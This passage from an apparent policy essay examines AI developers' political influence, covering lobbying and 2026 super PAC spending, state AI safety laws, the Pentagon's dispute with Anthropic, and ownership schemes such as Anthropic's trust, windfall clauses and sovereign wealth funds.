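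In the paper's model, competition reduces what a favorable rule is worth to firms. Suppose two rival firms each make $9 million a year in profit, and a rule that keeps out foreign competitors would raise that to $16 million. Each firm gains $7 million, or $14 million together. If the firms merge, they make $20.25 million without the rule and $36 million with it, a gain of $15.75 million. The merged company also has no rival that could benefit from the rule without helping to pay for it.

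Cowgill and colleagues found little sign that companies lobbied more before a merger to get it approved. The increase in lobbying also lasted. A company that set up its own lobbying team went on to lobby in 87 percent of the remaining half-years. But the study measures spending on influence and doesn't show whether companies got what they lobbied for. Cowgill and colleagues also cite McCarty and Shahshahani, who compared whole industries and found no strong link between economic concentration and concentrated lobbying. The largest AI developers grew mainly by selling more, so the evidence on mergers applies to them only indirectly.

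In a 2014 study of whose wishes become policy, the political scientists Gilens and Page compared the answers to 1,779 survey questions about proposed policies, asked between 1981 and 2002, with what the US government did in the following four years. Taken alone, the views of people with middle incomes predicted policy well. When Gilens and Page also accounted for the views of people at the 90th percentile of income and the positions of interest groups, the estimated effect of middle-income views fell from 0.64 to 0.03, while that of high-income views was 0.76. Several journalists concluded that the United States was an oligarchy, though Gilens and Page had not called it one.

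Bashir (2015) objected that average citizens and the richer group wanted nearly the same things, so only the few policies they disagreed about could show which group the government follows. In simulated data with the same overlap and a true effect of 0.4 for average citizens, the method estimated their effect at essentially zero in more than a fifth of the trials. In the original data, average citizens got their way about as often as the richer group when the two disagreed. When at least 80 percent of a group wanted a change, it happened 47 percent of the time for average citizens and 52 percent for the richer group.

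Gilens and Page published a response to Bashir, but the criticism has continued. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, shows that the common practice of studying only the policies on which income groups disagree creates Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in part of the data misrepresents the whole. The claim that ordinary Americans have no influence therefore looks too strong. Neither side's data provide much evidence about AI founders, though. A household at the 90th percentile of income is comfortable but much less wealthy than a billionaire, and billionaires are so rare that ordinary surveys can't measure what they want or how often they get it.

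#### Why companies don't spend more

If companies could simply buy policy, they should spend far more on it than they do. The economist Gordon Tullock pointed this out in 1972, and *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) found that they still spent little thirty years later. Candidates, parties and other groups raised about $3 billion for the 2000 elections, in a year when the federal government spent $2 trillion. Forty percent of the 500 largest American companies had no political action committee (PAC), the kind of committee through which their managers could donate. Only 4 percent of PAC donations to candidates for Congress came near the legal limit of $10,000.

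One estimate implies that sugar producers got more than $5 billion in benefits over five years in return for $192,000 in donations. If such returns were common, other industries would donate much more than they do.

Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed nearly 40 studies of donations and votes in Congress. In three quarters of the tests, donations had no statistically significant effect or seemed to make members less supportive. They also analyzed House members' votes from 1978 to 1994 on bills that mattered to the Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. An extra $60,000 from corporate PACs moved a member's score by at most 2 points out of 100, while replacing a Democrat with a Republican moved it by more than 30. When they compared each member's votes only with the same member's votes in other years, the effect of donations disappeared.

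Floor votes in Congress capture only part of donors' influence. Richard Hall and Frank Wayman found in 1990 that donations affected how hard members worked on a bill in committee, where much of the drafting happens. A donor may also care most about a bill that never reaches a vote.

Ansolabehere and colleagues' explanation is also less convincing now. In 2000, some 21 million people gave an average of $115, so politicians could do without any single industry's money. Since 2010, American courts have allowed super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to an AI super PAC for the 2026 elections. Together they gave as much as about 430,000 average donors in 2000, before adjusting for inflation.

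### Lobbying by AI developers

OpenAI nearly doubled its spending on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, to $2.22 million, and Anthropic nearly tripled its own, to $3.53 million. These figures come from a Financial Times report summarized in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. The companies want to limit regulation and shape the rules on data centers and control of advanced models. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly as much as in earlier years.

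Lobbying spending continued to rise over the summer. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* that OpenAI and Anthropic spent a record $3.17 million in the second quarter. According to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), the two companies and the chip maker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61 percent more than a year earlier. Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any big technology company.

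These amounts are a small share of federal lobbying. Organizations reported a total of $5.33 billion in 2025, according to LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*. At their pace in the first half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic would together spend about 0.2 percent of that in a year. A wider group of eleven technology and AI companies and their trade associations spent $20 million in the first quarter, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026), or about 1.5 percent of the average quarterly total in 2025.

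### The 2026 midterm elections

Two networks of super PACs took opposite sides on AI regulation in the elections of November 2026. One of them, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. It started in August 2025 with around $100 million. Its biggest donors include Andreessen and Horowitz, as well as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

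The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic also gave at least $20 million to an associated nonprofit, Public First Action, on condition that it didn't spend the money on elections.

The AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, more than a quarter of it on a single Democratic congressional primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost despite Public First's larger spending, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and was not an opponent of regulation. Bores later said that the money had helped draw attention to AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future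 AI Super PAC* (2026).

The networks were much more cautious after the primaries. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge's analysis of federal records. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the industry had realized how unpopular it was. The largest exception was the Senate race in South Carolina, where super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Fortune tallied the closest races and found that most of the Republicans backed by either network lost.

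*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to data centers helped shape important races as Democrats won control of Congress. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Super PACs can make their results look better by backing candidates who would win anyway. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC and the model for the AI ones, said it had supported the winner in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to losing campaigns. The crypto industry helped defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024 and spent $64 million to stop him from returning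 in 2026, but he won.

In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted nine losses for the crypto and AI industries in the twelve competitive races that had a result the day after the election. Crypto companies supplied about $170 million of the $250 million that the two industries spent, so these totals are better evidence about crypto than about AI.

The super PACs' spending may have had an effect despite their election losses. Politicians in safe seats may remember who supported them, and White argues that much of the super PACs' power comes from lawmakers' fear of them. Election results don't show when a legislator drops an AI bill out of fear. That fear is probably weaker after November. Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which makes its spending harder to trace, and a watchdog group alleges that this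 breaks federal disclosure rules.

#### A few cents in every hundred dollars

The table compares political spending with the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Spending | Amount | Revenue | Spending per $100 of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's federal lobbying, first half of 2026 | $3.5 million | Anthropic, same period: $16.3 billion | 2 cents |
| OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Nvidia's federal lobbying, third quarter of 2026 | $7.5 million | OpenAI and Anthropic, same quarter: $27 billion | 3 cents |
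| AI super PACs' spending on seats in Congress, 2026 elections | $79 million | OpenAI and Anthropic, yearly run rate: $131 billion | 6 cents |

The middle row overstates the developers' spending because it includes Nvidia's lobbying but not Nvidia's revenue. Much of the money in the last row came from investors and executives rather than the companies.

Tullock's puzzle therefore applies to AI developers too, which also means that they could spend much more. One percent of the two companies' yearly revenue is $1.3 billion, a quarter of all federal lobbying spending in 2025. If their revenue grew to $1.2 trillion by 2030, as it would on the path of a maturing industry, one percent would be more than twice today's total federal lobbying spending. Opponents of California's billionaire tax won after spending almost five times as much on that one vote as the AI super PACs spent on congressional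 races.

### State laws that companies fought

Developers have been more successful at weakening state laws than at preventing them. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to test their most expensive models for catastrophic risks and to be able to shut them down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

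The next year Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which Anthropic supported. Since January 2026 it has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. An earlier draft also required outside audits, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

New York's RAISE Act changed more before it became law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm, and it set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies and investors lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version much closer to California's law. The negotiated version dropped the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, but it kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents,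 which is shorter than California's. The law takes effect in January 2027 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

At its October run rate, Anthropic takes in the $1 million fine about every six and a half minutes, and it would have earned the original $10 million in little more than an hour. Lowering the fine hardly matters to a company of that size, so removing the ban was the bigger change. The laws' effect depends mostly on how the public, courts and other regulators use the information developers must publish.

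Illinois then adopted the requirement that California had removed, an annual independent audit of large developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026, and the requirement takes effect in 2028. It is the first state law to require such audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. When Pritzker signed it, Leading the Future had been threatening for almost a year to spend money against supporters of AI regulation. All three laws passed anyway, which suggests that the threat deterred state politicians less than the network's donors had hoped.

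#### Attempts to override the states

Companies that dislike state laws can ask Congress to override them. A single set of federal rules would spare developers from following up to fifty different sets, but overriding state laws without passing an equally strict federal law would reduce regulation. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Several large technology companies lobbied for the provision, while Amodei publicly opposed it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

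Supporters tried again later that year, but Congress left the measure out of its annual defense bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and New York has already opened registration for developers that its law covers. From January 2027, any bill in Congress to override the states will also need to get past a Democratic majority.

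So far, political spending and friendly officials have delayed AI bills and weakened their wording, but they haven't stopped the largest states from regulating AI. The companies disagreed with each other on nearly every bill.

### The Pentagon against Anthropic

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use them for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to agree.

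On February 27, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an enemy sabotage or spy on military systems. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

Hegseth first said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, but the formal designation covered only the use of Claude in work for the military. The difference mattered to Anthropic because Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply its compute and sell its models, are military contractors. Enforcing Hegseth's first statement could have damaged Anthropic more than any tax or fine described so far.

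Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two laws. In California, a federal judge blocked one designation in March and ruled in August that it was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other designation 2–1. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

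The government has a reasonable argument for wanting control. In 2022 Elon Musk refused Ukraine's request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea, where Ukraine wanted to attack Russian ships with drones. A company that can change or withdraw a system during a war can make a military decision that voters expect their government to make. But the Pentagon could have addressed this by buying from another company, as it did the same day. Designating Anthropic a security risk went further and punished the company for the limits it had asked for. The appeals court's reasoning could also apply to every developer that updates its own models, including all of Anthropic's competitors.

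Anthropic's business easily survived this. The Pentagon contract was worth at most a quarter of one percent of its October run-rate revenue, and its share sale in November went ahead while the designation was still in force. The government showed that it could exclude a developer from one market and frighten the developer's partners, but it didn't stop most companies from buying Claude.

The dispute gives mixed evidence on whether rich developers will escape democratic control. The government used its power against one of the richest, and the courts only partly restrained it. But it used that power to remove a company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which are among the technologies that could let a ruler ignore an election. A strong state can therefore control a company without making its citizens any safer. Anthropic was trying to limit what the state could do, but neither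 its customers nor its shareholders had elected it to do so, and a less scrupulous developer could use the same independence for worse purposes.

### Influence that costs nothing

Companies can influence a government without giving it any money. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1977 that business has a privileged position in democracies because governments need it to invest. Voters punish politicians for recessions, so officials avoid policies that might drive investment away, even if nobody lobbies them.

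AI companies are investing so much that a president considering strict new rules for AI would have to worry about construction jobs, the stock market and the pension funds that own technology shares. Anthropic and OpenAI together expect to spend about $1.2 trillion by 2030, nearly all of it on compute. If they spent it evenly and all in the United States, it would come to almost 1 percent of American output every year. The cloud companies are spending more on top of that.

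States compete for the same investment, and more than thirty exempt data center equipment from sales tax. Like the merchants in Bates and Lien's model, developers get better terms because they can threaten to go elsewhere. But the votes against data centers in November suggest that developers have more influence over officials than over residents, who have to live with the noise and the electricity bills.

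Governments also depend on AI companies as suppliers. Trump's order gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to stop using Claude, which they would not have needed if switching were easy. Switching gets harder as an agency builds its procedures around one system. A tax office that uses a single developer's model to check returns, answer letters and choose whom to audit might take years to replace it, and by then its staff may have forgotten how to do the work themselves.

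The government's bargaining power over an AI developer depends on whether it can buy from someone else. The Pentagon could risk a fight with Anthropic because three other developers were ready to sell to it. If only one company had been able to supply the best models, the Pentagon might have had to accept its conditions. Competition among developers therefore limits their political leverage as well as their prices. Open-weight models also limit this leverage, because no company can withdraw them from an agency that runs them on its own computers.

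Most other countries have fewer alternatives, and they depend on the American government as well as on American companies. In 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost access to his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him, according to the Associated Press. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court itself. A foreign ministry that relied on an American AI system would face the same risk for a much larger part of its work, although the best Chinese open-weight models are only a few months behind and could serve as an alternative.

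### What 272 experts expect

No study has measured the combined effect of these kinds of influence, so some researchers have asked experts. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 about 24 risks. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers.

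The experts rated the centralization of power as one of the five most severe risks over the next five years, along with dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, and false information. They thought it had more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 even if governments and companies took practical steps to reduce it. Only four other risks stayed above 10 percent in that scenario, including inequality and unemployment.

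These percentages depend on a broad definition of catastrophe, which includes more than a million deaths and global democratic collapse but also more than $100 billion in financial losses. A modest economic change could meet that definition, since the half-point fall in the American labor share between 2024 and 2025 cost employees about $150 billion. The experts also put all 24 risks above 5 percent with precautions in place, so a figure a little above 10 percent is less distinctive than it sounds.

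Saeri and colleagues say their results summarize expert beliefs rather than measured frequencies, and that small changes in the definitions could move a risk across the 10 percent line. The experts answered before the Pentagon dispute and the midterm elections. The power centralization category covers any group that controls powerful AI, including a government, so a high rating doesn't show that experts mainly fear companies. The experts gave AI developers and governments the most responsibility for preventing these risks, and judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to them. Developers and governments are also the organizations most likely to gain power, so preventing its centralization would require them to limit their own power.

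## Existing schemes for sharing ownership and control

An ordinary share gives its owner a right to income, through dividends or a higher price when the owner sells, and a right to vote on who sits on the board and on other large questions. Companies and governments can separate these rights. In June 2025 the US government took a "golden share" in US Steel, which lets the president veto plant closures but earns nothing. Two months later it acquired about a tenth of the chip maker Intel. That stake brings a claim on profits but no board seat, and the government promised to vote with Intel's directors on most matters.

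People who want the public to share in AI companies need to say whether they mean a right to income or a right to make decisions. Income could replace some lost wages, but only a right to make decisions could stop a developer from using its power badly.

### Who owns Anthropic and who runs it

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which had to describe the company's control structure before it could sell shares to the public, sets out five classes of stock, two of which consist of a single share. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each of the seven founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives the stakes of Amazon and Google from the final prospectus. The other percentages in the table assume about 18 billion shares in total, based on the $1.5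 trillion valuation and a price of $83 a share.

| Holder | Right to income | Right to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Seven founders | About 9% of the stock | One Class F share with 50.1% of general votes, enough to elect three of seven directors |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | One Class T share, which elects the other four directors |
| Buyers in the November 2026 public offering | About 6% | Class A votes, which together never exceed 49.9% |
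| Amazon | 14.6% | None |
| Google | 13.4% | None |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | About 5% | None |
| Employees | Their ordinary shares | Class E votes on a few narrow matters |

In a general vote, the founders can outvote all other shareholders combined. If every other shareholder wanted Anthropic to publish its electricity use and the founders didn't, the proposal would lose by 49.9 to 50.1 percent. The founders' share of the vote doesn't fall when the company sells new stock or when they give their own stock away. At Meta, by contrast, Mark Zuckerberg's extra votes belong to particular shares, so selling them would reduce his power. If Anthropic's founders give away 80 percent of their stock, as they have pledged, they will keep less than 2 percent of the income but still have 50.1 percent of the vote.

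However, the power to choose most of the board belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of up to five people with no financial stake in the company, rather than to the founders. The trust had four members in October, including Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Neil Shah, who runs a health charity and chairs the trust. The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that they don't run the company or set its strategy. But a board can dismiss a chief executive, so the trust could in principle appoint directors who would replace Dario Amodei. The trust can also block some major decisions under rules that Anthropic hasn't published, according to *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a reprint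 of a Wall Street Journal article.

The trust can be overruled, and Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together have enough votes to do it. This seems to be a change. Three weeks before the filing, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found nothing in the company's charter that let other shareholders override the trust without its consent, although its private agreement might have allowed it.

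Outside shareholders would gain influence if most of the founders couldn't agree on how to cast their special vote, which would then follow the split among the Class A shares. They would also gain influence if the special vote ended, which happens after 90 days with fewer than three founders in their joint company. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's board would then divide into three groups with three-year terms, so shareholders could replace only about a third of the directors they elect in any one year. The trust would still choose the majority of the board. Until then, investors have a claim on profits, but Anthropic doesn't expect to pay a dividend "in the foreseeable future", so they can make money only by selling to someone who will pay more.

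Amazon and Google have no votes in Anthropic, but they do have contracts with it. Zinner notes that Anthropic's suppliers, several of which also bought stock, have rights over when the company can draw financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Nobody has shown that a supplier has used these rights to pressure Anthropic, but a company that owes $900 billion for compute would find them hard to ignore.

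The public has neither right. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue over how directors do this, so a bookkeeper who lost a job to Claude and owns no stock can't. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must hold 2 percent of the stock or $2 million worth. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) concludes that only governments are left to oversee the company.

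A good argument for this arrangement is that investors who could replace the board might push Anthropic to release a dangerous model early, or to steer customers toward cutting staff because that sells faster. But protecting the company from that pressure leaves the final say with about a dozen people.

### OpenAI's foundation

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has both control of and a stake in the company that sells ChatGPT. Since October 2025 it has appointed the company's directors, and it can remove them. It also received about 26 percent of the stock, then worth some $130 billion, and will get more if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. Its percentage has probably fallen since, because OpenAI has sold new shares.

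On paper, this gives a charity much more than Anthropic's trust has, since the trust has no income to spend. But when the foundation took on this role, nearly all of its directors also sat on the board they were supposed to supervise. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who are both elected, are a better safeguard because they can take a charity to court if it neglects its purpose. The two attorneys general negotiated conditions before letting the reorganization go ahead.

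A legal right to decide can also mean little in practice. OpenAI's nonprofit board had full authority to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but the staff forced his reinstatement by threatening to leave. Anthropic's trustees could run into the same problem if they ever used their majority against the founders.

### Promises to give the money away

The stock that Anthropic's founders have pledged to donate was worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Donating it would leave each founder with about $4 billion. Staff pledges, company matches and the company's own fund could together provide $156 billion for philanthropy.

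Few fortunes this large have come with such a large pledge, and the money could do a great deal of good, but the founders decide who gets it. They might reasonably spend it on malaria or AI safety research, where it would probably save more lives than payments to American office workers. Displaced workers who disagreed could not vote them out. Spread over twenty years, the $112 billion pledge also comes to only $5.6 billion a year, less than 0.04 percent of the American wage bill.

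Anthropic's own promise is the Public Benefit Fund. According to the company's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the fund starts with 5 percent of the shares, and the board may, but need not, add 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline. Vonk puts the fund at 6.5 percent of the stock after the November sale. If each 50 percent rise is measured from the previous step, a tenfold rise in value would allow five additions and could take the fund to 15 percent. If every rise is measured from the baseline, it would allow eighteen additions and could take the fund to 41 percent.

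Anthropic says the fund could make large donations or pay particular groups directly, such as workers hurt by AI, though nobody outside the company has a claim to the fund's money. It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. That rule doesn't cover the founders' personal money, some of which has already gone to a super PAC. Because the fund is a subsidiary of Anthropic rather than a charity, it is more flexible but lacks the outside supervision that OpenAI's foundation has.

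#### The windfall clause

A windfall clause is a company's promise to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues developed the idea in a 2020 report from Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. The company starts to owe money when its profits exceed a set share of world output, and the fraction owed rises in brackets, like an income tax. A company that thinks such profits are unlikely expects to give up almost nothing by signing, so the best time to ask companies to sign is before anyone knows which of them will earn the windfall.

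A windfall clause might take nothing from profits below 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent, and 20 percent of profits between 1 and 10 percent. World output is now roughly $120 trillion, so the first bracket ends at $120 billion and the second at $1.2 trillion. A company with a yearly profit of $2.4 trillion would owe about $251 billion. Anthropic would owe nothing even if it earned the $87 billion a year that its share price implied in early December. The four giants in Goldstein and Salib's imagined 2045 would also owe nothing, because each keeps only $100 billion of its $10 trillion in revenue. A windfall clause can share out monopoly profits, but it pays nothing if wages fall while competition keeps developers' margins thin.

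O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American courts would enforce such a clause, because company law gives directors wide freedom to donate and a signed contract binds later managers. Collecting the money would be harder. A company can keep its profit low by spending everything on compute, as developers now do with much of their margin, or move its best business into a new company that never signed. By the time the clause applied, the company would also be one of the richest organizations in history and could afford to fight the clause or renegotiate it.

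No leading developer appears to have signed a clause of this kind. OpenAI came closest in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. Its 2025 reorganization abolished the cap before any investor had reached it and gave investors ordinary stock.

### What Alaska and Norway have done

Alaska has put at least a quarter of its oil royalties into its Permanent Fund since the 1970s, and the fund is now worth more than $80 billion. Since 1982 it has used money from its investments to pay a yearly dividend to nearly everyone who has lived in the state for a full calendar year, including children. The dividend has ranged from $331 in 1984 to $3,284 in 2022, and it was $1,000 in 2025.

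The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu tested whether the dividend makes people work less. They compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states whose job markets had moved in the same way before 1982. The share of Alaskans with a job didn't change, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or about a sixth. Jones and Marinescu think that some people worked less, but that others found work because residents spent their dividends in local shops and restaurants. The dividend is one or two thousand dollars a year, far too little to live on, so we can't infer from this result what people would do if a dividend replaced most of their wages.

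Alaskans are very attached to the annual dividend from the state's Permanent Fund. In 1999, 83 percent of voters rejected a proposal to let the state spend some of the fund's earnings on public services. When oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the 2016 dividend, leaving $1,022 per person. The state's supreme court upheld the veto because the legislature has to approve the money every year. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 on a promise to pay the full amount, then tried to cut state funding for the University of Alaska by about 40 percent, which set off a campaign to recall him. The legislature has bargained over the dividend every year since. Alaska has no income tax or general sales tax, so a larger dividend usually means less money for schools and roads. The dividend also gives citizens income without much say in how the fund invests.

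Norway's fund pays no personal dividend. It holds about $2 trillion, or some $360,000 for each Norwegian, and withdrawals go into the state budget. Except in bad years, governments are supposed to withdraw no more than the fund's expected return after inflation, now estimated at 3 percent a year. Three percent is about $60 billion, which covers roughly a quarter of government spending. Parliament lowered the estimate from 4 percent in 2017, which politicians in most countries would find hard to do.

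Norway's sovereign wealth fund invests only abroad and owns an average of about 1.5 percent of the world's listed companies. It may not hold more than 10 percent of the votes in any company or invest in most unlisted companies, so it can't buy shares in OpenAI yet. It votes at shareholder meetings and usually loses when it opposes management. In November 2025 it voted against a Tesla pay package for Elon Musk that could be worth $1 trillion, but more than three quarters of the votes cast approved it.

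Norway does show a way around one of the tax problems described earlier. A European government can't tax profits that an American developer books in the United States, but it can own shares in the developer. Most governments lack the money to buy them, though. Norway bought its foreign shares with money it got from taxing oil profits at 78 percent and owning part of the fields.

### How large a public stake would have to be

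AI developers have also proposed funds of this sort. In 2021 Altman suggested that large companies contribute 2.5 percent of their value in shares each year to a fund for all American adults. Anthropic listed national wealth funds among its policy ideas in October 2025. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) called for a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth and might pay them the returns directly. The paper left open who would provide the initial money.

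The table shows how large a fund would have to be to make up for each of three falls in American wage income. It assumes that the fund pays out 3 percent of its value a year, as in Norway, that total income stays at its present size, and that the government gets the shares for free. If the government borrowed to buy them, it would keep only the difference between their return and the interest on the debt.

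| Fall in labor's share of income | Wages lost per year | Fund needed | Compared with Anthropic's value in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a point (2024 to 2025) | $150 billion | $5 trillion | 2.3 times |
| 1.3 points (2025 to third quarter of 2026) | $400 billion | $13 trillion | 6 times |
| 15 points (extreme scenario for 2030) | $4.6 trillion | $153 trillion | 70 times |

Anthropic's own fund is worth about $100 billion. At 3 percent it could pay out $3 billion a year, or $9 for each American.

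The last row is too pessimistic because share prices would rise if profits did, so it's better to work that case out from income. When labor's share falls from 60 to 45 percent, the rest of national income rises from 40 to 55 percent. About 17 points of that would go to replacing worn-out equipment, which leaves 38. To receive the 15 points that labor lost, the public would need to own 39 percent of the country's companies, land and buildings. Getting there would take about twenty years under a version of Altman's plan that covered all of them, but the scenario takes four. A smaller stake would be enough if output grew quickly, since total pay wouldn't fall if the economy expanded by a third.

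A fund that held only AI developers would probably fail to replace lost wages. In the example where AI replaces $1 trillion of wages and a rival keeps the price at $8 a task, the leading developer's margin is $30 billion, so a fund that owned the whole company could replace only 3 percent of the lost pay. Without a rival, the margin is $950 billion, but the public would still have to own the whole company to replace 95 percent of the lost pay. When developers compete, most of the savings go to employers and their customers, so a fund also needs shares in the firms that use AI, which OpenAI's proposal allows.

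Equal dividends also give no more to the people who lose most. Sharing $150 billion among all Americans would give each about $440, including a bookkeeper who has lost $60,000 and a lawyer who has lost nothing.

### The state as a shareholder

A government that relies on AI profits may want to protect them. Suppose a public fund owned a tenth of the leading developer in the $100 task. The fund would receive $3 billion a year with a rival in the market and $95 billion without one, while buyers of the task would lose $920 billion if the rival disappeared. The $95 billion would help a finance minister balance the budget, and the buyers' loss would be spread across millions of bills, so the government might press competition authorities and safety regulators to favor the developer.

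Norway has already changed its own rules to avoid selling shares in companies it depends on. Its sovereign wealth fund follows ethical rules that can require it to sell a company's shares. In November 2025 parliament suspended those rules after the finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, warned that they might force the fund to sell its shares in the largest American technology companies because Israel uses their cloud services. Norway owned only a percent or two of each company and depended on them for part of its pensions. The suspension was meant to be temporary, and the government reasonably argued that selling shares in the world's biggest companies would make the fund riskier. A country that had replaced much of its wage taxes with AI dividends would find that argument much harder to resist.

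Spreading the fund's holdings across the whole economy weakens the conflict, because a developer's monopoly profit then comes partly from the fund's other companies. A cap on the fund's stake in each company, like Norway's 10 percent, also keeps ministers from running the companies, but it gives the public income and almost no control. A golden share would bring in little money but would give whoever is president a veto over the most capable AI systems. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, it isn't obvious that this would make citizens safer.
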